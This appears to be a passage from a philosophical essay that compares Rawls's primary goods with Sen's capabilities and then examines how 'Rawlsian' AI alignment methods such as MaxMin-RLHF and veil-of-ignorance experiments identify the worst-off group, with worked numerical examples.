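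Rawls therefore returned to what citizens need. He considered treatment very urgent when it allows people to resume their lives as cooperating members of society, while cosmetic medicine is not, at first glance, a need. He thought legislators should balance the claims of childhood, working life and old age as a single person would if they had to live through all three.

These replies work best for someone who has an accident, receives treatment and goes back to work. They probably also cover Arrow's haemophiliac, although Rawls wrote mainly about people who fall below the minimum for a time. They work less well for Mara. If she can never work, Rawls has set her case aside. If she can work, his theory supports the equipment and access she needs for her job and for taking part in politics, but it is less clear what it offers her outside work and politics.

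### Life outside work and politics

According to Lowry, Rawls and Sen disagree about this remaining part of life. He starts from Rawls's distinction between having a liberty and the *worth* of that liberty, which depends on how well a person can advance their ends. Mara has the same legal freedom of movement as Leo, but it is worth less to her.

Lowry argues that, in politics and employment, Rawls's principles already require a government to look beyond goods. It must check who votes and who wins office to find out whether political liberties have their fair value, and who finishes school and who gets good jobs to find out whether opportunities are fair. If the results vary with sex, race or family wealth, and not just with talent and dedication, the government has to consider acting. Lowry regards these checks as a way of measuring capabilities under another name.

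For social and personal life, Rawls uses income and wealth instead. He does not want the state to decide which leisure activities or relationships make a life go well, and he assumes that a given amount of money is equally useful to everyone within the normal range. Lowry thinks Sen's objection succeeds here. Suppose a woman can walk but would need an operation to be able to run. She doesn't need to run in order to study, work or vote, so on Lowry's reading a Rawlsian government would not pay for the operation. It would pay for a standard artificial leg but not usually for one designed for sport.

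Daniels extends Rawls's theory by arguing that society should meet health needs so that people have a fair share of the *normal opportunity range*, meaning the life plans that reasonable people in their society are likely to form. On this view, the haemophiliac's treatment falls under fair equality of opportunity, so nobody has to weigh it against income in the index of primary goods. Rawls cited this work with approval.

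Lowry doubts that Daniels's extension can cover social life without becoming Sen's view. Suppose people in some society usually meet their friends in cafés. If access to cafés matters because friendship is part of a good life, the state is judging which activities are valuable, and the normal opportunity range becomes equivalent to capability, as Daniels acknowledges. If access matters only because people find jobs and political allies in cafés, the theory gives no weight to friendship itself.

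Placing health under opportunity also raises a question about priority, because fair opportunity ranks above the difference principle. Strict priority could require spending more on health whenever this made opportunities fairer, even if the incomes of the poorest fell. In 2001 Rawls said he did not know whether the priority of opportunity should be as strict as he had made it. Relaxing that priority would again require weighing health against income, as Arrow predicted.

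### Capabilities need weights too

Suppose Mara can't walk but reads well, while another person walks easily but can't read. Someone who wants to help the person with fewer capabilities has to decide how important walking is compared with reading. The same kind of problem arose in comparing the miners with the clerks, because each group had more of a different primary good.

Sen admits that combining capabilities into an index is a serious problem, in many ways like that of combining primary goods. He expects people's preferences to be similar enough to settle some comparisons. For the others he relies on a society's established conventions about what is important, so the weights will vary between cultures. His objection to Rawls does not depend on solving this problem, because primary goods could miss Mara's disadvantage even if nobody knew how to rank her against the person who can't read.

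Counting options cannot replace judging their value. The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing one of Sen's later books in the London Review of Books, remarks that a new washing powder creates indefinitely many new choices, such as the choice between buying it and buying any other product. It also removes some, including the chance to make an informed choice of washing powder without considering the new one. According to Williams, Sen answered that any criterion runs into such difficulties and that people have to use good judgement in actual circumstances.

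This answer does not supply the public standard that Rawls wanted, though it may satisfy an economist advising a government. Lowry says that a government guided by capabilities would need a public list and ranking of valuable functionings. If basketball is not on the list, being unable to play it does not count as a disadvantage. Lowry interprets Rawls as worrying that such a list would probably reflect the dominant group's ideas about how to live.

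Capabilities are also hard to observe, because they include things that people could do but don't. Lowry's solution is to compare what different groups do. If 30 per cent of a town's adults use its sports centre but only 3 per cent of its wheelchair users do, an obstacle may be keeping wheelchair users away. This method can detect some disadvantages that a survey of satisfaction would miss, because the gap would appear even if the wheelchair users had grown used to staying away and no longer minded. But the same gap would appear if they preferred other activities, so officials would have to investigate further before deciding that anyone lacked a capability.

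Thomas Pogge, who studied under Rawls, defended resources against capabilities in 2002. He argued that compensating people for low capability requires the state to rank their natural endowments below other people's, which may be demeaning. He thought institutions should instead treat bodily differences as variety and distribute resources fairly among people who differ. Mara can then complain, without accepting that her body is inferior, that the town spent public money on buildings that only people who walk can use. Pogge's argument deals well with steps and narrow doors, but it is less helpful when a town has already made its buildings accessible and Mara still needs more money than Leo to live an ordinary life.

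Williams doubts that the choice of measure matters much in the worst cases. Malnutrition, disease, ignorance and insecurity are bad on any reasonable view, whether one measures utility, resources, primary goods or freedom. The choice matters more for questions such as women's education and employment, but people disagree about which capabilities women should be able to develop. Williams thinks Sen would need a further theory to explain why many women have failed to recognise their own capabilities.

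Williams is right that the measures agree about people who are poor, hungry and miserable all at once. But Sen constructed the case of the contented disabled person so that they would disagree. Her income and satisfaction are ordinary, so only a measure of what she can do shows her disadvantage.

### Adding to Rawls's theory or replacing it

Philosophers still disagree about whether capabilities belong in Rawls's theory. According to *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*, Sen and Martha Nussbaum, the leading proponents of capabilities, both consider them compatible with the theory, but in different ways. Sen would incorporate them into primary goods, while Nussbaum treats her own list of capabilities as part of an *overlapping consensus*, a set of political principles that people can support for different religious or philosophical reasons.

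Gilardone argues that Sen's 1979 lecture misled readers by presenting capabilities as an extension of Rawls. She thinks the two approaches differ more deeply, and that this became clear in Sen's 2009 book *The Idea of Justice*. In that book, Sen rejects trying to describe perfectly just institutions and instead asks which of the available arrangements is more just. If she is right, putting capabilities into the index would leave much of Sen's disagreement with Rawls unresolved.

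Lowry proposes a compromise that would leave the difference principle as it is, with income and wealth as its measure, and add an *inclusion principle* requiring society to reduce the disadvantages that disability causes in social and personal life. Citizens would draw up a public list of valuable activities for this purpose alone. They would ask whether it is important that disability should not prevent people from taking part in an activity, rather than whether the activity is good for people in general. Someone could therefore support accessible ski slopes and public funding for sit-skis while opposing a subsidy for skiers in general.

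This limits the danger that the state will promote a favoured way of life, since it does not encourage anyone to ski. Citizens would still have to rank the activities on the list and decide how much to spend on them. The inclusion principle also covers only disability, so it would not help the miners, whose extra heating costs come from the climate. The difference principle would still rank them level with the shop workers.

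## What "Rawlsian" AI systems measure

Rawls and Sen disagree about how to identify the worst off, but neither would judge by satisfaction alone. Some AI researchers use a measure close to satisfaction. They build systems that learn from people with conflicting preferences, and apply maximin to a score for how well the outputs suit each group.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) contains an early example. It accurately summarises Rawls's second principle as requiring inequalities to be of greatest benefit to the least well-off. But its formula replaces the least well-off with the least contented, because it makes an AI agent maximise the lowest utility that any human assigns to an outcome. The work notes that such an agent would act "only to help the least contented", which may not be politically realistic.

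### Learning a score from comparisons

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives each response a score, called its reward. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

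Reward models commonly use the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If two responses have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

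*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when groups of annotators with different preferences share one reward model, the model learns an average of their choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators prefer a detailed response to a short one nine times in ten, and the other 20 per cent prefer it one time in ten. The pooled probability is 74 per cent, so the reward model scores the detailed response higher and the minority gets answers it dislikes. The paper also proves a lower limit on how much a group loses in this way, which rises as the group's share of the data falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

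### How MaxMin-RLHF works

MaxMin-RLHF gives each group its own reward model. The developer chooses the number of groups but doesn't need to know who belongs to which. The developer assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model makes their past choices most probable. If one reward model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, the products are 0.504 and 0.072, so the annotator goes in the first group. The developer then retrains each reward model on the choices of its current members, and repeats both steps until the process settles. Statisticians call this kind of procedure *expectation–maximisation*.

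A single language model must then serve all the groups. It is the model π that maximises

min over groups *u* of E[*r*ᵤ] − β*D*(π, π₀).

Here E[*r*ᵤ] is the average reward that group *u*'s reward model gives to π's responses across many prompts. *D* measures how far π has moved from the starting model π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. In each round of training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

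Chakraborty and colleagues take this objective from what they call the Egalitarian rule, which they attribute to Sen's work on social choice. They do not cite Rawls. Their objective is utility maximin with groups in place of individuals and rewards in place of utilities.

The first test of MaxMin-RLHF used film reviews and GPT-2, a small language model. It simulated a majority of 80 per cent who preferred text with positive sentiment and a minority of 20 per cent who preferred short text. A sentiment classifier and a rule favouring shorter text produced their choices. With a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive but long-winded text, whereas with MaxMin-RLHF its text was both positive and short.

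The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. Each of the three datasets, P1, P2 and P3, had two groups of annotators, A and B, with different preferences. When ten times as many annotators came from group A of P1 as from group B, a single reward model correctly predicted 71.6 per cent of the majority's choices but only 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than chance. With equal numbers from each group, the grouping procedure had put every annotator in the right group after four rounds.

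GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won when judged by each group's preferences.

| Training method | P1 (A, B) | P2 (A, B) | P3 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
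| One reward model, ten A to one B | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF has the highest figure for the worse-served group in every dataset. The contrast with the bottom row is partly due to the data, because the paper describes the annotators for MaxMin-RLHF as evenly split. The middle row is the fairer comparison, and MaxMin-RLHF beats it by about 1 to 8 percentage points. With only 50 prompts, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Real annotators are also unlikely to divide as neatly as the two simulated groups.

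### What came after it

Later work has built on the idea. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats the max-min objective as the limiting case of a family of rules for combining rewards, much as Arrow derived maximin from average utility. *MPO* (2025) finds that MaxMin-RLHF has notable practical limitations and proposes mixing preferences in a later processing step. *APPA* (2026) adjusts how it combines groups' rewards as training proceeds. To evaluate a model, it gives each group a score between 0 and 1 on every test question, averages each group's scores, and reports the mean and the lowest of these averages.

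Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that preferences should not be combined at all, because a single reward serves an "average user" who represents no real person well. A model that learned each person's preferences separately, within safety limits common to everyone, would not need a rule for choosing between groups. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites MaxMin-RLHF alongside several personalised methods and one that aims for alignment in proportion to population.

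Personalisation works better for a writing assistant than for a decision that binds everyone. A hospital system cannot give each patient a separate rule for allocating donor hearts, so someone must still combine the preferences.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that MaxMin-RLHF and some competing methods make the rule for combining preferences more explicit. It adds that some of these connections are still at the preprint stage and are not settled practice.

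### A score without a zero

Like utilities, rewards record what people prefer, whatever goods those people have. They have a further weakness as a measure of who is worst off, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding the same number to both leaves every probability unchanged. As *ResponseRank* (2025) notes, comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to an added constant, including in RLHF.

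MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model separately, so each group's rewards have their own unknown constant. If language model P has an average reward of 3 for group A and 2 for group B, and model Q has 2.5 and 4, maximin selects Q, because Q's lowest value is 2.5 and P's is 2. If 5 is then added to all of B's rewards, they fit B's comparisons exactly as well as before. But P now has 3 and 7 and Q has 2.5 and 9, so maximin selects P, even though no annotator has changed a choice.

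The comparisons contain no information about the additive constant in a trained reward model's outputs, so something else must set it, perhaps the network's starting values or details of the training. Chakraborty and colleagues' published algorithm compares the groups' average rewards directly, without first giving them a common zero. Its choice of which group to help in each round therefore depends on the constant, although their proof about single reward models and the win rates in their table do not.

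Adding up the rewards would avoid this problem, since adding 5 units to B's rewards raises the totals of P and Q equally. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) reports that, within a standard family of welfare functions, only the utilitarian sum does not depend on where each person's zero is set. Maximin compares people's reward levels, which the Bradley–Terry model does not determine.

The gap between two responses' rewards is not a reliable measure of people's gains either. The gap is 2.2 if a group chooses one response over the other nine times in ten, and 0.4 if it does so six times in ten, so it reflects how consistently the group chooses. A group may choose inconsistently because its members disagree, even if each of them cares a great deal about the answer.

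Developers can remove the unknown constant by *normalising* the rewards, which means putting every group on a common scale. One method subtracts the reward each group gets with the starting model, leaving only the group's gain. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) lists a similar rule from bargaining theory as egalitarian. That rule maximises the smallest gain any party makes over what it would get if the bargaining failed. Another way to normalise is to set each group's worst attainable result at 0 and its best at 1.

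In the table, the starting model has a reward of 2 for A and 0.5 for B. The attainable results run from 0 to 4 for A and from 0 to 8 for B.

| Scale | Model P (A, B) | Model Q (A, B) | Maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards as first fitted | 3, 2 | 2.5, 4 | Q |
| 5 added to B's rewards | 3, 7 | 2.5, 9 | P |
| Gain over the starting model | 1, 1.5 | 0.5, 3.5 | P |
| Position between worst and best | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.63, 0.5 | Q |

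Adding a constant to B's rewards no longer affects the last two rows, but they give different answers about who is worst off. Under both models, group A has the lower figure if we measure gains, and group B does if we measure position between worst and best. Measuring gains favours whoever has gained least from training, even a group that the starting model already served very well. Measuring position assumes that the best attainable result is equally good for everyone and the worst equally bad, so a group that barely minds which model it gets counts as having as much at stake as one that minds a great deal. Either method may be reasonable for some purpose, but both depend on a judgement about who is worst off that can look like a technical detail.

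The same issue arises when researchers average preferences. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each person's preferences as a list of weights and averages the lists, which it states "requires fixing a common normalization". It scales each list so that the squared weights add up to 1, and mentions making the weights themselves add up to 1 as an alternative. Suppose one person cares only about survival, while another cares equally about survival and waiting time. In the average, survival gets about 2.4 times the weight of waiting time under the first method and 3 times under the second.

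Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, argue for methods that don't depend on the scale of anyone's reward function. They point out that a person's behaviour fits a reward function equally well if that function is shifted or stretched, and that economists and philosophers have long doubted comparisons of utility between people. They measure how well an AI system's policy suits someone by the share of all possible policies that the person ranks below it. In their experiments, the most appealing rule was quantile fairness, whose guarantees are stated in terms of these shares.

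These shares need neither a zero nor a unit. However, they measure how far a person gets their way among the available options, not how well they are doing. If nearly every possible policy would be terrible for Ben and bearable for Ann, a policy that each of them ranks above 90 per cent of the others counts as equally good for both.

### Error and loss

In fair machine learning, which studies whether prediction systems treat groups fairly, some researchers apply maximin to accuracy. They choose the system that minimizes the highest error rate of any group. But a group with a low error rate can still fare badly. Suppose a bank's software correctly predicts that nearly all applicants from a poor district would fail to repay, and rejects them. It misjudges 4 per cent of applicants from that district and 10 per cent from a rich one. The rich district is worse off when measured by error rate,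 though the poor district gets hardly any loans.

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) treats fairness in automated decisions as only one part of justice, so a system could pass a fairness test in a society that remained unjust.

A related quantity is the *loss*, a number that training tries to reduce. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) trains a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, and minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. Roughly, a group's loss is low when training has raised the probability of the responses it prefers relative to those it rejects. Because this can make the average worse, the paper also offers a compromise formula:

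(1 − χ) × (weighted average loss) + χ × (highest group loss).

Setting χ to 0 counts only the average, and setting it to 1 counts only the worst-served group.

The loss depends on differences, so the unknown constant cancels out. Another problem is that some groups are harder to predict than others. If a group's members choose one response over another nine times in ten, even a perfect prediction of those odds leaves an average loss of 0.33 per comparison. If they split evenly, the lowest possible loss is 0.69. The group with the highest loss may therefore be the one whose members disagree most, and further training for that group might achieve nothing.

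### Trees behind the veil of ignorance

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) proposed using Rawls's veil of ignorance to choose principles for AI. It suggested that people behind the veil might insist that advanced AI bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea in five online studies.

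Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with the help of an AI assistant. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed these members were people. Each member had a field, and some fields had many more trees than others. Participants expected their payment to rise with the number of trees harvested from their field.

Each participant chose between two principles for the assistant. Under one, the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping the members with the richest fields. Under the other, it would help the members who were most disadvantaged at the start. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the others chose behind the veil, before finding out. The last column of the table shows how many times higher the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were behind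 the veil.

| Study | Participants | Version | Odds behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the harvest | 9.3 times |
| 2 | 890 | The same, with a larger sample | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

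The two large studies give the more reliable estimates. The first figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

After the round, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose now. In study 2, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now gain by switching. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had not. Explanations that mentioned fairness also predicted choices behind the veil much better than attitudes to risk did. This supports Rawls's later view that the case for his principle should not rest on fear of risk, though people's explanations may not reflect how they made their choices.

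The measure in these studies is much closer to Rawls's than a reward is. Trees are a resource that anyone can count, and nobody gets extra help for finding money dull. The assistant's principle also identifies the worst-off by their position, since it helps whoever has the poorer fields. Because there is only one good, nobody has to weigh trees against anything else. Participants often chose to help the worst-off when trees were the measure, but the studies can't show whether they would also choose to help whoever was least satisfied.

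Study 3 also unintentionally illustrated Sen's objection on a small scale. In the real-time game, some participants harvested fewer trees than people with poorer fields, because they were less skilled or tried less hard. Weidinger and colleagues note that someone with a rich field could have the smallest harvest and still get no help, since the assistant's help depended only on the field. They excluded 421 participants from the analysis of repeated choices for reasons like this.

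One round of tree harvesting is very different from a lifetime's prospects, and the participants could choose between only two principles. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed principles that guarantee the worst-off a certain return and then maximise within that limit. Such principles resemble the moderate rival to the difference principle that Rawls found hardest to argue against.

### Who gains when rewards replace primary goods

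Replacing primary goods with rewards could give extra weight to people with demanding preferences, as utility maximin did for Arrow's claret drinker. Whether this happens in MaxMin-RLHF depends on the constant in each group's reward. A group that is hard to please may score higher than an easily pleased one because its constant happens to be higher. With unadjusted rewards, then, demanding groups don't reliably gain priority, and a group may get it only because its constant is low.

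If developers normalise each group's scores from its worst option to its best, demanding groups do gain. Suppose most available language models score 0.9 for group A, which is happy with almost any of them, and 0.2 for group B, which likes only a few. B then counts as worst off and largely determines which model everyone gets, even if A's members are poorer and depend on the system more.

Hostile preferences can gain weight in the same way. If one group's members prefer answers that insult another group, their reward model will score polite answers low, and a polite language model may leave them with the lowest reward. The max-min formula doesn't exclude such preferences. The experiments can't show how often this would happen, since no human annotators took part. A developer could exclude insults before applying the formula, and Gârbacea proposes universal safety constraints of this kind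 for personalised models. But the developer would then have to judge which preferences deserve to count, and the comparisons alone don't provide a basis for that judgement.

A deprived group with modest wishes might also look well off, as people with adapted preferences do when we measure utility. In MaxMin-RLHF, such a group might find nearly all answers about equally acceptable, so its average reward would hardly differ between language models. If its constant is high, the algorithm ignores the group. If its constant is low, the algorithm keeps optimizing for a group whose score it can hardly raise. The score doesn't show that the group is deprived in either case. The experiments contain no deprived group, because the simulated annotators had preferences but no incomes or living conditions.

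The method adds to this problem by grouping annotators according to their taste in answers, so a rich and a poor annotator who both like short answers belong to the same group. Chakraborty and colleagues use "minority" to mean people who are few in number or have unusual preferences. Protecting them from the majority is worthwhile, but they need not have less of anything than other people. People who never compare answers, perhaps because they have no internet access, do not belong to any group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly notes that the pooled choices of unrepresentative contractors do not amount to society's preferences.

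Another objection, made in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022), is that researchers appeal to principles Rawls designed for the basic structure of society when they need principles for individual actions. This is partly right about the preference-based methods. MaxMin-RLHF averages over many prompts and *APPA* over many questions, so neither applies maximin to each output separately. A language model can therefore serve a group badly on some questions and make up for it on others, so using these averages is a little like judging prospects instead of particular events. But the result still describes how people fare with one service, and someone with excellent prospects in life may have the lowest score.

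### What the label claims

Researchers could reply that "Rawlsian" is only a convenient name for a formula. Economists have used it that way since the 1970s, and Rawls's 1982 footnote left some room for the formula in economics. The reply is particularly strong for MaxMin-RLHF, which claims only to follow an egalitarian rule about utility and so can't fairly be faulted for omitting primary goods.

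Developers may also have only preference data. A company that collects comparisons of answers usually doesn't know its annotators' incomes or powers of office, and asking might invade their privacy. And preferences are the right thing to measure for some questions, such as when the only issue is whether answers should be long or short.

This defence applies to the choice to measure preferences, but not to the missing zero, which is also a problem for utility maximin. Even with this defence, Rawls's arguments do not support the formula. His argument from reciprocity concerns shares of social goods, and the participants in the harvesting studies chose how to distribute trees. A developer who wants to give priority to the least satisfied group needs a separate argument.

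### Goods as the measure

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the difference principle to AI without changing what the principle measures. He argues that modern society's institutions are partly made of technology. Software now influences who gets bail, welfare payments, public housing, loans and job offers. He thinks that when AI has such a role in a major institution, the principles for that institution also apply to the AI.

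Gabriel gives two reasons, both from Rawls. Such systems have profound effects on people's chances in life. They also affect *background justice*, the conditions that stop many separate transactions from adding up to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing. He is less sure about search engines and recommendation systems, which clearly have profound effects but may not affect background justice.

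Under his version of the difference principle, a system fails if it makes the most disadvantaged worse off in absolute terms, however efficient it is. A system that improves on the status quo may also fail, because it should make them as well off as they could be under any alternative design. He measures how well off people are by their social primary goods. He adds that compensation is not always enough, since money may not repair the damage a badly designed system does to people's standing.

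Suppose a government must choose between two programs for assessing welfare claims. The first finds more of the benefits that people are entitled to and gives claimants an average income of 12,600, but repeatedly flags them as suspected cheats. The second gives them an average of 12,000 and treats them with more respect, which officials grade as 2 extra units of the social bases of self-respect. The programs tie if each unit is worth 300 in income. As with the two policies for the cleaners, choosing between the programs requires a weight for self-respect relative to income, and Gabriel does not propose one.

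Some cases may avoid this. Gabriel thinks the basic liberties might now include protection against invasive surveillance. If the first program violated such a liberty, Rawls's order of priority would rule it out, and nobody would have to put a value on the intrusion. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* focuses on opportunity, which Rawls also ranks above income. But as with health, placing more harms under liberty or opportunity raises the question of how strict their priority should be. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* draws on Rawls's justice as fairness for AI guidelines, and the same question applies to any guidelines that use his ordering.

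One could also treat access to AI as a separate primary good. If most jobs and public services came to depend on it, access might be useful for almost any plan of life, which is Rawls's test for a primary good. Officials could count subscriptions or hours of use without asking how much anyone enjoys them. They would still have to decide how much income makes up for poor access. If they instead counted access as something income buys, it would add little to the index. Sen's objection would also apply, since people who speak a language the system handles badly would get less from the same subscription than others do.

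A developer can also use primary goods to identify the least advantaged group and preferences to compare models for that group. Suppose the developer knows from income data that group B is the least advantaged, and no available language model would change that. The developer can then ask which model B prefers. Q scores 4 for B and P scores 2. Adding 5 to B's rewards raises the scores to 9 and 7, but Q still wins because the developer compares B's rewards only with each other. If A were the poorer group, P would win by 3 to 2.5, and adding a constant to A's rewards wouldn't change the winner.

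Like Rawls's method for weighting the index, this method relies on what the least advantaged would prefer. It requires data about people's circumstances that developers seldom collect with their comparisons, and B's preferences may have adapted to having little. A better chatbot is also a small benefit compared with a higher wage. But the method needs no comparison of satisfaction between groups, and a group can't count as the worst off merely because it is hard to please.
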